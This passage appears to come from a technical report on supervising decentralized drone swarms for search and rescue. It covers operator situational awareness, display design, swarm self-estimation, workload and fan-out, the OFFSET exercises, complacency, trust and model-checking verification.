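Extending each drone's path in a straight line often gives a poor forecast because the drones keep responding to one another. Suppose the swarm has formed two groups whose nearest members are 190 metres apart, and the gap is growing by 1 metre a second. With a radio range of 200 metres, the cohesion rule still pulls the groups towards each other for the next 10 seconds. Then the last link breaks, the pull stops and the groups may separate for good. No drone makes an unusual movement at that moment. A map that shows only positions gives little warning, whereas one that also draws the radio links would show that only one link was left.

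People can also misjudge where a swarm is. *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* describes experiments that used groups of triangles to represent robots. The researchers had found earlier that people judging the center of a motionless group placed it too far in the direction the group seemed to be heading. They then asked participants to predict where the center of a moving group would be.

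*The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) compared four displays. People who saw only the swarm's average position and an ellipse around it predicted its future state as accurately as people who saw full information. Two displays that showed only a few leader robots led to worse predictions. This is a problem for a laptop that receives data only from nearby drones, because it also shows a small part of the swarm, and one that nobody selected.

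### Measuring what operators know

The most common objective test of situational awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter pauses a simulation without warning, hides the screen and asks the operator about the situation at that moment. The experimenter might ask where the robots are (perception), which area has lost the most robots (comprehension) and how many will be in danger a few seconds later (projection). The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record.

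The correct answer to some questions is a list. Suppose drones 3, 8 and 12 have stopped, and the leader names 3, 8 and 15. One scoring method divides the number of drones on both lists (two) by the number on at least one list (four), which gives 0.5. The score falls if the leader misses a stopped drone or names a working one.

SAGAT needs a reliable record of the true situation. A simulator provides one, but on the moor the laptop's picture may be wrong, so a test would need independent tracking of every drone. The test also cannot pause real aircraft in flight while the leader answers questions.

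*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) used SAGAT with 31 people who guided 20 simulated robots toward a target. The robots had a limited communication range, and each moved toward the best places that it and its neighbors had found. The robots could not detect certain hazards, which disabled any robot that entered them. Participants received text alerts about these hazards and marked them by tapping cells on a tablet map. They could also swipe to push nearby robots in a chosen direction.

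Each participant completed two rounds of three five-minute tasks, one each with scattered, moving and spreading hazards. Twice per task, the screen went blank while the participant answered 14 questions. The researchers measured performance by the distance between the target and the center of the robots that were still working.

In the second round, people with higher SAGAT scores tended to bring the robots closer to the target. The correlation between score and distance from the target was −0.61 overall, −0.64 for perception, −0.32 for comprehension and −0.60 for projection.

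These figures warrant caution. The researchers focused on the second round partly because it had more significant correlations, which tends to exaggerate a relationship. The paper also gives the perception figure as −0.57 elsewhere. It reports a correlation of −0.51 between SAGAT scores and participants' ratings of their own awareness, which would mean that people who knew more rated themselves lower, but it interprets this as the opposite. The self-ratings did not correlate significantly with performance, so they would be a poor substitute for testing what operators know.

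Performance also changed between rounds, while overall awareness scores, measured with SAGAT, did not change significantly. The median distance from the target fell from 7.8 to 2.5 metres with scattered hazards but rose from 2.4 to 9.5 metres with moving ones. Wattearachchi and colleagues also cite a study in which a new fighter aircraft improved pilots' awareness but did not make their missions satisfactory, partly because the pilots had not fully adapted their tactics.

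### Comparing displays

Any display of a large swarm has to leave something out, and the omission may be what the operator needs to know.

| Display | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Individual icons | Each robot's position and condition | What the robots are doing as a group |
| Group summary | The group's center, spread or common direction | Gaps, stragglers and splits |
| Heat map | How many robots are in each area, or how recently they searched it | Which robots are there and where they are going |
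| Consensus variables | The values the robots are agreeing on | Anything outside that agreement, such as an obstacle |
| Mixed-reality table | Robots, routes and completed work on a three-dimensional model | Robots outside the part of the model in view |

Icons worked reasonably well in the tablet study, which showed active robots in dark blue, disabled ones in light blue and trapped ones in yellow. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) report that at least one working robot ended within 12 metres of the target in 98% of all 186 tasks, and at least half the working robots did so in 85%. The farthest robot ended that close in only 19%. Moving hazards disabled a median of seven robots out of 20, compared with 3.5 for scattered hazards.

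The researchers did not test another interface, and the robots could find the target on their own, so these figures do not show how much the icons helped. The robots coordinated locally, but the tablet showed all their positions in real time, which is an unusually complete view of a decentralized swarm. The results may therefore not carry over to an operator with late or missing reports.

A group summary takes less effort to read but can make very different situations look alike. If ten drones are at one end of the moor and ten at the other, their average position is in the middle, where there may be no drones at all. Polarization, the length of the drones' average heading arrow, is about 0.8 if 16 of 20 drones fly the same way and four have random headings, but also if half fly 37 degrees to the left of the average heading and half fly 37 degrees to the right. The first swarm may have four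 faulty drones, while the second is splitting in two. An ellipse that was good enough for predicting a swarm's motion could therefore be inadequate for finding faults.

A heat map suits the search leader's main question of where nobody has looked. But an area can look unsearched either because no drone has been there or because the drones that searched it are out of contact, so the map should mark areas without recent reports separately. Wattearachchi and colleagues mention heat maps as an existing way to observe swarms, but their study tested icons.

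Displays of consensus variables come closest to showing a group intention. For drones agreeing on an altitude, the screen might show every drone's current value. The leader would see the range narrow from 40–60 metres to 49–51 metres and know that the group had nearly settled. If the drones settled at two altitudes, the leader would see two clusters of values, which a single average would hide. Such displays could help people time their commands better to the simulated swarm that Nagavalli and colleagues used. The display still depends on receiving the drones' values, and the drones can agree on an unsafe altitude.

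*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed-reality table for supervising drones. Through a headset, the operator sees a miniature city with small drones moving around it, along with inspection points, building boundaries and the surfaces already scanned. A flat map and a text status board appear beside the city. The operator can zoom in on a drone, change its route or fly it manually while the others continue automatically. In an early version, the view centered on a drone when a pilot selected it, then followed it. Pilots lost track of the wider mission, so the researchers made the transition gentler.

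Six experienced drone pilots used the system to inspect simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones. Each mission lasted seven minutes and had three SAGAT pauses. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Questions about | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission: perception | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Mission: comprehension | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Mission: projection | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
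| Drone status: perception | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Drone status: comprehension | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Drone status: projection | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Pilots knew less about the condition of individual drones when they had 10 or 15 than when they had five. The smaller differences mean little, because there were only six pilots and their scores varied widely. The rise in mission perception is also hard to interpret, because the question may have become easier. Pilots were asked which of five buildings had drones working on them, and with 15 drones, "all of them" was probably right more often. Xu and colleagues credit the rise to the display of scanned surfaces.

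Several design details would be useful for swarms too. The miniature showed the uncertainty in each drone's position, up to 3 metres, and marked the signal as lost when the uncertainty exceeded 1 metre. Two pilots suggested grouping drones, for example by building, so that they could monitor one group at a time. In a decentralized swarm, these groups would have to change as the drones merged and separated.

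FleetScape is much weaker evidence about decentralized swarms than about fleets with shared coordination. Each drone chose its next surface from a ranking, but a common queue controlled the initial assignments to reduce conflicts, and the headset received data from every drone. The researchers did not compare it with another interface, so the scores could have fallen because of the number of drones, the display or both. They also acknowledge that the simulation left out problems such as communication delays and unreliable links.

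### What a swarm can report about itself

If the laptop cannot receive data from every drone, the drones can estimate the group's state among themselves, and any drone near the laptop can send it the result. The University of Sheffield's Swarm Awareness project, which began in 2019, studies how robots can estimate the size of their swarm, the proportion committed to a choice, and whether the group has reached a decision. Individual estimates are noisy and may disagree, so the robots use consensus algorithms to agree on a shared one.

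The drones can use the consensus rule to compute the center and ellipse that worked well in the display experiment. Each drone starts with its east and north coordinates, the square of each, and their product, and averages these five numbers with its neighbors' numbers. The averages of the two coordinates give the center, and all five averages together give the spread. Each drone exchanges five numbers however large the swarm is, and the laptop needs contact with only one drone.

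However, the estimate takes time to spread, and the drones keep moving while they calculate it. Consensus is slow in a long line of drones, so the estimate is likely to be most out of date when the swarm has stretched out, which is also when the leader most needs to know the swarm's shape.

Robots can count themselves in a similar way. One drone starts with the value 1 and the other nineteen start with 0. When all twenty have averaged their values, each holds 0.05, and dividing 1 by 0.05 gives 20. If the network then splits into groups of 12 and 8, each drone still holds 0.05, so both groups continue to report twenty drones.

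A split halfway through the calculation can be worse. Suppose the values in the group of 12 add up to 0.7 and those in the group of 8 add up to 0.3. The larger group settles on 0.058 and reports about 17 drones. The smaller group settles on 0.0375 and reports about 27. All the drones in each group agree on a count, but it matches neither the size of their group nor that of the whole swarm.

The drones could instead share a list of identities, with the time each drone last sent a message, and count only the drones that sent one in the past minute. After the split, the counts would fall to 12 and 8 within about a minute. Each count would be accurate for its group, but the lists get longer as the swarm grows, which offsets some of the reduction in communication from using local rules.

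A split can also produce two opposite decisions. Suppose the drones are choosing a landing site, and 13 favor the north field while seven favor the south. They treat the choice as final when at least 60% of the drones in contact with one another agree. A ridge then divides them into a group of 12, with 11 for the north field, and a group of eight, with six for the south. Both groups pass the threshold, so each declares a decision. If the laptop receives messages only from the smaller group, the search leader gets a report that the swarm has chosen the south field, although most of the drones are preparing to land in the north.

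The report would be less misleading if it included the number of drones it was based on, such as "six of eight drones favor the south field". The laptop recorded that 20 took off, so it could warn the leader that 12 were unaccounted for. The team could also set the threshold at 12 drones, 60% of those launched, so that neither group would declare a decision during the split. But if nine drones crashed, the remaining 11 could not reach the threshold even if they all agreed.

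## Workload, trust and complacency

Even with an accurate picture of the swarm, a search leader must divide their attention among twenty drones and can become overloaded if many need help at once. If the drones run well for hours, the leader may stop checking them. Distrusting the drones adds to the leader's workload, while trusting them too much leads the leader to miss failures.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage at a required level of performance. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich linked fan-out to neglect time, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below that level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring performance back to that level.

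Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a rescue drone can search alone for 300 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 20 seconds of the leader's attention (its interaction time). During those 300 seconds the leader can attend to 15 other drones, so the fan-out, the number of drones one leader can handle, is 300/20 + 1 = 16. Doubling the neglect time with better software, or halving the interaction time with a better screen, would raise the fan-out to 31. Lowering the required level of performance also raises it. A leader who accepts drones hovering idle for a few minutes can neglect each one longer, but the search will be slower.

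In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood described how to measure in practice the number of robots one person can control. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that when their participants searched with simulated robots, the benefit of adding robots leveled off at about eight. The 2014 study found that some tasks have no such plateau.

A fan-out of 16 assumes that the drones take turns perfectly and the leader never pauses. If both times instead vary randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distributions common in queueing models, a drone that needs help in a group of 16 waits about 54 seconds on average before the leader gets to it. About 13 drones are then working at any moment instead of 15. With eight drones, the average wait is about 13 seconds.

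Random timing is still an optimistic assumption, because it treats the calls for help as unrelated. If a gust of wind disrupts ten drones at once and each needs 20 seconds of help, the last one waits three minutes, though the leader's average workload over an afternoon hardly changes. In the most demanding task in *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, a robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds, so ten such robots would occupy one operator for 31% of the time. The study notes that this kind of average sets no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

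Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated identical, independent aircraft and found that including waiting times cut the predicted fan-out, the number of aircraft per operator, by up to 67%. The main source of delay was loss of situational awareness, since an aircraft may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. Such delays reduced fan-out by 36% even when the automation acted by itself unless the operator stepped in. A 67% cut would reduce a fan-out of 16 to about five, and a 36% cut would reduce it to about ten.

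The formula also treats robots as independent. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two robots pushing the corners of a box. The operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight, so adding a second robot more than doubles the work. In a decentralized swarm, correcting one drone changes what its neighbors respond to, which can shorten or lengthen the time before they need attention.

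Group commands create the opposite problem. If the leader spends 20 seconds on an order to twenty drones, the interaction time is one second per drone and the formula gives a fan-out of 301. With a hundred drones it gives 1,501. Neither figure measures how many drones with unusual problems the leader could attend to individually. Neglect benevolence also undermines the formula, because a swarm that is still settling may perform better the longer the operator leaves it alone.

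### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The most detailed field evidence comes from OFFSET, the US military program whose crowding problems Brown and Adams analyzed. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded emphatically that one person can. They measured the workload of two commanders at the program's final exercise in November 2021, where air and ground vehicles searched a mock town for markers representing people, explosives and intelligence.

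The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a miniature of the town with the vehicles in it. The team had written a mission plan beforehand, made up of tactics such as surveying a building. The commander released the plan in stages and could then add tactics as information came in. To survey a building, the commander often only had to select it, and the central dispatcher chose suitable vehicles nearby.

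Both commanders had helped develop the system. They had been on the project since 2017 and typically used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Other people watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and relayed messages, and a team leader told the commander which tactics were needed. The study therefore shows what two experts could do with a support crew, but provides little evidence of how a newly trained operator would cope.

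To estimate workload, the researchers recorded heart rate, breathing and posture with a chest strap, speech with a microphone, and background noise with a meter. Software trained on an earlier laboratory task combined these into a score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

Across 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates reached overload, equivalent to about 31 minutes. Adams and colleagues give the share as 3.2%, although those counts work out at 3.1%. None of the estimates showed underload. The overload was concentrated in a few periods:

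| Period | Usable estimates | Overload | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 shifts | 12,181 | 377 | 3.1% |
| 16 November, while visitors watched | 432 | 70 | 16.2% |
| 16 November, after most visitors left | 1,216 | 57 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, early afternoon, with high winds and network failures | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, afternoon, with two commanders (one measured) | 1,046 | 0 | 0% |

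While the visitors watched, the commander had to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. Commanders normally waited for blocked vehicles to find their own way out, but this one issued new orders sooner to spread the swarm across the town. The extra orders contributed to the overload.

The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds on 17 November, while the mobile network was failing and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles. Much larger groups had caused less trouble on other days, so the number of vehicles was a poor guide to the commander's workload. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* quotes Adams as saying that overload was frequent but lasted "just for a few minutes at a time". A few minutes is still a long time for small drones whose batteries last 10 to 20 minutes.

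The workload scores have serious gaps. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft, even though commanding the swarm was a heavily visual task. The noise meter produced valid readings only 22% of the time in the five shifts where it worked, and the researchers replaced the rest with random values based on those readings. Stress probably raised some scores by increasing heart rate. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, compared with 47 for the software's estimates. The scores are therefore better evidence of when workload rose than of exactly how often it became excessive. The study also did not use a test like SAGAT to measure how much the commanders knew about the swarm.

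The figure of 100 vehicles covers everything launched during a shift, not the number moving at one time. On 16 November the team added 30 simulated vehicles after the first 35 minutes, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles.

In interviews afterwards, both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles for a task increased their workload. One felt "red lined" when he could not trust the dispatcher to choose them. On one occasion the dispatcher had been mixing real and simulated drones, so he had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. He described running the preplanned missions as fairly low workload, though stressful at the start. A commander could control a hundred vehicles mostly because the plans were written in advance and software assigned the vehicles.

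All the vehicles reported to the central dispatcher, so the result does not show that one person can oversee a fully decentralized swarm. One commander named network delays as another cause of feeling overloaded. The delays left vehicle positions at least half a minute out of date, and he said, "We were flying blind." They were a fault in the OFFSET system, but in a decentralized swarm such delays could be a normal result of relaying reports from distant robots.

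### One operator and 174 vehicles

Taranta and colleagues report that the other OFFSET team, led by the defense company Northrop Grumman, had one operator control even more vehicles at the same exercise, 174 at once (84 in the air and 90 on the ground). The operator drew search areas and routes on a map, and software turned these sketches into tasks for the vehicles. One opening plan needed only nine tactics and 14 sketched areas, routes and other markings to deploy every available vehicle.

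The operator worked with a commander who decided what the swarm should do, a health engineer who watched the network and diagnosed faulty robots, and a field officer who led eight or nine support staff. The team had about one person for every 14 of its 174 vehicles. Some of the staff served as safety observers or made the frequent battery changes, and Taranta and colleagues expect to need fewer of them as the technology matures. But they say they divided the roles according to how much responsibility one person could handle without overload, which suggests that the operator could not easily have done the commander's and engineer's work as well.

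The vehicles also did less in the mission than the team had hoped, because errors in positioning and sensing kept the ground robots from entering buildings. The team mostly carried out the opening phase of deployment and surveillance. Taranta and colleagues conclude that the operator maintained sufficient situational awareness, but they report no measurements of awareness or workload. Their planned next step is a user study in simulation, once more tactics are ready.

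| | Adams's team | Taranta's team |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single-operator result described | 103 vehicles deployed during a shift, some simulated | 174 physical vehicles at once |
| Who decided what to do | Commander, with instructions from a team leader | A separate commander |
| Workload evidence | 12,181 usable estimates from two people | None reported |
| Communication | Through a mobile network base station | Directly between robots |
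| Task assignment | Central dispatcher | Central tactics program, with robots bidding for tasks |

The robots in Taranta's team communicated in a decentralized way, relaying messages for one another, but a central tactics program commanded them. If the program failed or lost contact with a robot, the team could no longer command the affected robots. The researchers planned to remove this weakness by moving the program onto the robots. Their result is good evidence that one person can launch and direct a large fleet through well-designed software, but it provides no evidence about supervising a swarm without such a program.

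### When the swarm changes size

In both OFFSET teams, vehicles left and rejoined the mission throughout a shift. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues tested whether the workload at a given swarm size depends on what the operator was watching just before. They recruited 34 people online and divided them between two studies. Participants watched seven-second clips of a simulated flock in which one drone vanished between two and four seconds in. After each clip, they reported which of four colors the missing drone had been, then rated their workload from 1 to 7.

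In the first study, 16 people watched clips of swarms of four to 20 drones, and the number of drones stayed the same or changed by two between clips. After a decrease, people tended to rate their workload as high as or higher than when the swarm had been that size all along, as though some of the effort of watching the larger swarm had carried over. After an increase, they tended to rate it the same as or lower than when the size had not changed, as though they had eased into the larger swarm. Accuracy hardly depended on the direction of the change.

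The second study used 18 people, swarms of eight to 24 drones, and changes of up to 16 drones. With a change of four, easing in still appeared, but the lingering workload was less clear. Both effects disappeared with a change of eight or more. Hunt and colleagues think a large change may act as a mental reset. Accuracy, however, fell after an increase of eight drones and improved after a decrease of eight.

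A simpler explanation for part of this may be that people base each workload rating partly on the previous one, especially when the clips look alike. Ratings would then stay high after a small decrease and low after a small increase, even if no effort had carried over. The experiment cannot easily separate the two explanations, because it relied on self-ratings for workload and measured no physical signs of effort.

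Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually and using larger changes in their number to clear lingering workload. A large increase would be risky, since accuracy fell after one in the experiment. On the moor, it might be better to bring several drones back for batteries together than one at a time, but this would leave a larger gap in the search. The experiment offers only weak support for such a choice, because a search leader supervises for hours rather than seven seconds, and software could usually report a vanished drone automatically. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

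### How complacency develops

Complacency develops when checking an automated system rarely turns up an error and other work needs attention. Suppose each of twenty drones reports the ground it has searched once a minute, and one report in a thousand is wrong. The swarm produces 1,200 reports an hour, including slightly more than one wrong report. A leader who checks one report a minute would find an error about once every 17 hours. The reports would seem perfect to the leader, while real problems that need attention keep coming in by radio.

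In practice, complacency is hard to separate from overload. An operator who skips some checks for lack of time is not necessarily complacent, but may not resume them when the workload eases.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency. In its first part, 24 people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and the participants had to catch any that the automation missed.

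For some participants, the automation consistently corrected either 14 or nine out of 16 malfunctions. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected about 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied detected about 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Poor monitoring therefore depended on the competing tasks as well as on the automation.

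Even the better automation in this experiment failed twice every ten minutes, far more often than most working systems. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) found that people were less likely to notice a single failure near the end of a half-hour session than near the beginning. A drone that first malfunctions in the third hour of a search might be even harder to notice.

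In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. Shifting attention from the automation to manual tasks can be sensible most of the time, so complacency is hard to correct by telling operators to be more careful. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice from a decision aid or fail to act because the aid gave no warning.

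These experiments used cockpit and process-control simulations, not swarms. The swarm studies have tested parts of the problem separately. Capiola and colleagues' participants looked for failing robots in 30-second clips, and those in Hunt and colleagues' study had seven seconds, so neither group had time to become complacent. The OFFSET commanders worked for hours with many competing demands, but Adams and colleagues measured their workload, not the failures they missed. Swarm operators would face the conditions that produce complacency elsewhere, so it is reasonable to expect it in them too. It is much less certain how many failures they would miss, and after how long.

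### Trust when robots fail

An operator's trust in a swarm should roughly match the swarm's reliability. An operator who trusts it too little may abandon a mission that would have succeeded or take over work that the robots could do. The OFFSET commander who could no longer rely on the dispatcher's choices had good reason for his distrust, but it increased his workload. An operator who trusts the swarm too much may let it continue when it is failing.

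In 2020, Capiola and colleagues showed people recordings of simulated swarms that lost different shares of their robots, and people were less willing to rely on the swarms that lost more. The viewers could not influence the swarm and had no money at stake. Hamdan and colleagues changed both conditions. Each of their 23 participants worked with a simulated swarm of 256 robots that searched for targets, and earned 10 cents on top of their hourly pay for every target the swarm found. One minute into each three-minute trial, the swarm lost 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% or 50% of its robots. The participant could then change the swarm's direction once.

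| | 5% lost | 50% lost |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness rating (out of 5) | 3.67 | 3.09 |
| Intention to rely on the swarm (out of 5) | 3.60 | 3.22 |
| Time before changing direction | 33 seconds | 14 seconds |

People trusted the swarm less and stepped in sooner after the largest loss, but across all six levels none of the effects was statistically significant. The pandemic had cut recruitment short and left the study with too few participants, so the observed effects were slightly smaller than the smallest it could reliably detect. The results therefore don't confirm the 2020 finding or give good reason to reject it.

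Participants who rated the swarm as more trustworthy also tended to say they would rely on it (correlation 0.35), but their trustworthiness ratings did not predict how long they waited before intervening (correlation −0.01). The researchers treated a quick intervention as a sign of lost trust, although a participant could have had a good reason to redirect the swarm, or could have waited because of neglect benevolence. The display told participants when robots had failed, so the experiment tested how they reacted to known losses, not whether they would notice them.

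A search leader who knows exactly how many drones have been lost may still trust the swarm too much or too little. If the search needs at least 80% of its drones, losing 15% should hardly change the leader's confidence in success, but losing 25% should change it completely. One robot with dead motors can also hold back the others, even when most of the swarm looks healthy. To judge whether to rely on the swarm, the leader needs to know what the remaining drones can still do.

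### Keeping operators engaged without overloading them

Workload-adaptive automation estimates how busy an operator is and takes on more of the work when the estimate is high. It can hand work back when the estimate is low, so that the operator stays involved. Adams and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory system of this kind, built by Heard and colleagues. People supervised one simulated aircraft while handling four tasks on separate monitors, and the system used workload estimates to adjust how much it did and how it interacted with them. The system improved their overall performance.

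The same software estimated commanders' workload at the OFFSET exercise but did not change the automation in response. If it had, the measurement problems in the field would have mattered more. A stressed commander standing almost still could appear physically overloaded because of a fast heartbeat, and the system might take away a task they were handling well. A brief peak in workload could trigger a change that takes the commander longer to understand than the peak would have lasted. The system could wait for half a minute of high readings before acting, but it would then respond later to real overload.

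Such a system also has less to take over in a decentralized swarm. If there is a dispatcher, the system can start choosing vehicles automatically. A decentralized swarm has no central task list for it to manage, though it could hold back minor alerts or group them on the leader's screen. Holding back alerts when the leader is busy may also increase complacency, because it gives the leader even less reason to look.

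Giving operators an active task can help them monitor. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used a flight simulation like the one from 1993. Partway through three 30-minute sessions, some participants took over the automated engine task for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than before. A search leader could do something similar by regularly flying one drone back over ground that the swarm had marked as searched. A 20-second check every five minutes would take about 7% of the leader's time.

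Active work can also add to the workload it is meant to balance. At the OFFSET exercise, workload rose when commanders created their own tactics, particularly when they chose vehicles one by one. One commander said this left no attention for higher-level work. Manual checks therefore suit quiet periods best, and an operator may need permission to skip them in busy ones. In a decentralized swarm, the leader would also have to expect nearby drones to react to the one under manual control.

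Failure training addresses misplaced trust more directly. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced the aid's rare failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still incompletely. Training simulators for swarm operators could include failures that are easy to miss, such as a drone with a fogged lens that keeps marking ground as searched.

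Rehearsing failures before a mission would be safer than simulating them during it. Both OFFSET commanders found it stressful to select simulated vehicles while real ones were connected and had to stay on the ground. A simulated fault on the search leader's screen could cause similar confusion and distract the leader from a real fault.

A second operator can also help, depending on how the two share the work. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes a study of engagement with 28 participants and eight real robots. The researchers concluded that strict specialization might not be best, because some overlap in responsibilities gave operators flexibility and increased their trust in each other. At OFFSET on 18 November, two commanders instead divided their part of the town between them. One said that his workload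 fell, and his scores never reached overload. The other, whose workload the researchers did not record, said that his rose because he had to explain what he was doing and work out which of them had caused events near the boundary. He had also taken charge of the mission plan, so the first commander's workload may have fallen partly because the second took on some of his work.

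## Verifying what the whole swarm will do

Operators can miss failures, so safety depends heavily on what engineers can show about a swarm before it launches. Testing one drone is not enough, because a drone that is safe on its own may be unsafe near an identical one. Suppose a drone flying at 4 metres per second needs 4 metres to stop and detects obstacles 6 metres ahead. In every test, it stops 2 metres short of a mast. When two of these drones meet head-on, they need a combined 8 metres to stop but detect each other at 6, so they collide even though both brake exactly as they did in the tests.

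Other requirements apply only to the swarm, because a single drone cannot overcrowd a landing field or split into two groups. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) add that a designer has to show that the swarm will achieve its task and will not do anything undesirable along the way.

### Checking every possible run

The 2018 survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* notes that field tests and simulations cover only particular instances of a swarm's behavior. Model checking covers all of the behavior, but only within a mathematical model. An engineer describes the states the system can be in and how it moves between them, then writes a requirement in temporal logic. A program searches every state the model can reach and either confirms the requirement or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it.

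Dixon's *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* describes how researchers checked a rule meant to keep wireless robots together. Each robot drives forward and regularly checks which others are in range. If too few reply, it turns around, and once enough reply again, it turns in a random direction. The researchers modeled a few robots on a small grid and checked whether robots that lost contact would regain it. The check found runs in which they never did. These runs matched a known weakness of the rule, which can fail when a single link joins part of the swarm to the rest.

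Whether the swarm met the requirement depended partly on how the researchers modeled time. When the robots moved in turns or at independent times, the requirement failed for every group and grid size they tried. They judged that moving all the robots at once was the best approximation, although real robots do not keep perfect time. The requirement was also weaker than the one they wanted, because a swarm can split into two groups in which every robot still has enough neighbors.

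A small model can expose a flaw in a large swarm, because some counterexamples from a small grid also apply to a larger one. But a larger swarm may have flaws that the small model doesn't show, and larger models quickly become unmanageable. If each robot can be in five states, ten robots have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint states. If the model also records which square of a ten-by-ten grid each robot occupies, the number rises to about 10²⁷. According to *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), experiments that gave every robot its own detailed probabilistic model were feasible only with fewer than four robots.

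### Counting robots instead of tracking them

If the robots are identical, the model can record only how many are in each state. For n robots with five possible states each, there are C(n + 4, 4) possible combinations of counts, which is the number of ways to divide n identical robots among five groups.

| Robots | Joint states | States when counting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 15 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 |
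| 20 | about 95 trillion | 10,626 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 4,598,126 |

The model is smaller because it leaves out the robots' identities and positions. If 18 drones are searching and two are returning, the counts are the same whether those two are a kilometre apart or about to collide. The model therefore cannot show whether drones stay five metres apart, whether their radio network is connected, or whether drone 7 ever comes home. It also cannot show whether a robot with dead motors holds the robots around it in place, because that depends on where they are.

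Konur, Dixon and Fisher used counting to study foraging swarms of 100 to 500 robots in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*. Each robot is searching for food, grabbing it, carrying it to the nest, going home without any, or resting. Each second, a searching robot has a fixed chance of finding food, and a robot trying to grab food has an 80% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of losing sight of it. Robots give up searching or grabbing after 50 seconds, and each trip home and each rest takes 50 seconds.

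The model applies these chances to whole groups. If 20 robots are searching and each has a 30% chance of finding food, six move to grabbing and 14 keep searching. The researchers also tracked the swarm's total energy, E:

E(t + 1) = E(t) + 250D − 50S − 50G − 2R − 4H

Here D is the number of robots completing a delivery in that second, and S, G, R and H are the numbers searching, grabbing, resting and going home without food. Suppose that two robots in a swarm of 100 are searching, one is grabbing, 48 are resting, one is going home and 48 are carrying food. The first four groups use 100 + 50 + 96 + 4 = 250 units in a second, which a single delivery would offset. The sum leaves out the robots carrying food because the 250 units earned by each delivery already account for what carrying uses.

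The swarm starts with 2 million units. One requirement was that, from 2,000 seconds until the end of the run at 10,000 seconds, its energy never falls below that starting level. In temporal logic, the question is:

P=? [ (t < 2000 or E ≥ E(0)) U (t = 10000) ]

P=? means "what is the probability that", and U means "until". PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities, calculated a probability of 0.59 that the statement in the first pair of parentheses stays true until the clock reaches 10,000.

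The check covered swarm sizes from 100 to 500 and chances of finding food from 0 to 1. For any one combination, the model calculates the counts from averages, without random variation, so the 0.59 appears to be the share of combinations that meet the requirement, not a particular swarm's chance of success. Swarms might always succeed when food is plentiful and always fail when it is very scarce. In simulations of 100 robots, energy rose when the chance of finding food was above 0.5 and fell when it was below.

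In another check, which gave a firmer answer, Konur and colleagues confirmed that energy in a swarm of 100 to 500 robots never dropped below 1.9 million units as food became steadily scarcer.

Both results rest on strong assumptions. The model ignores collision avoidance, and in these checks a robot's chance of finding food does not depend on how many others are searching, so crowding cannot reduce performance. The researchers also rounded the number of robots to the nearest whole number, which can remove rare events. If ten robots each have a 4% chance of doing something in a given second, the average number that do it is 0.4, which rounds to zero. The event then never happens in the model, although the real chance that at least one robot does it is about 34% each second.

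### Verifying a swarm of any size

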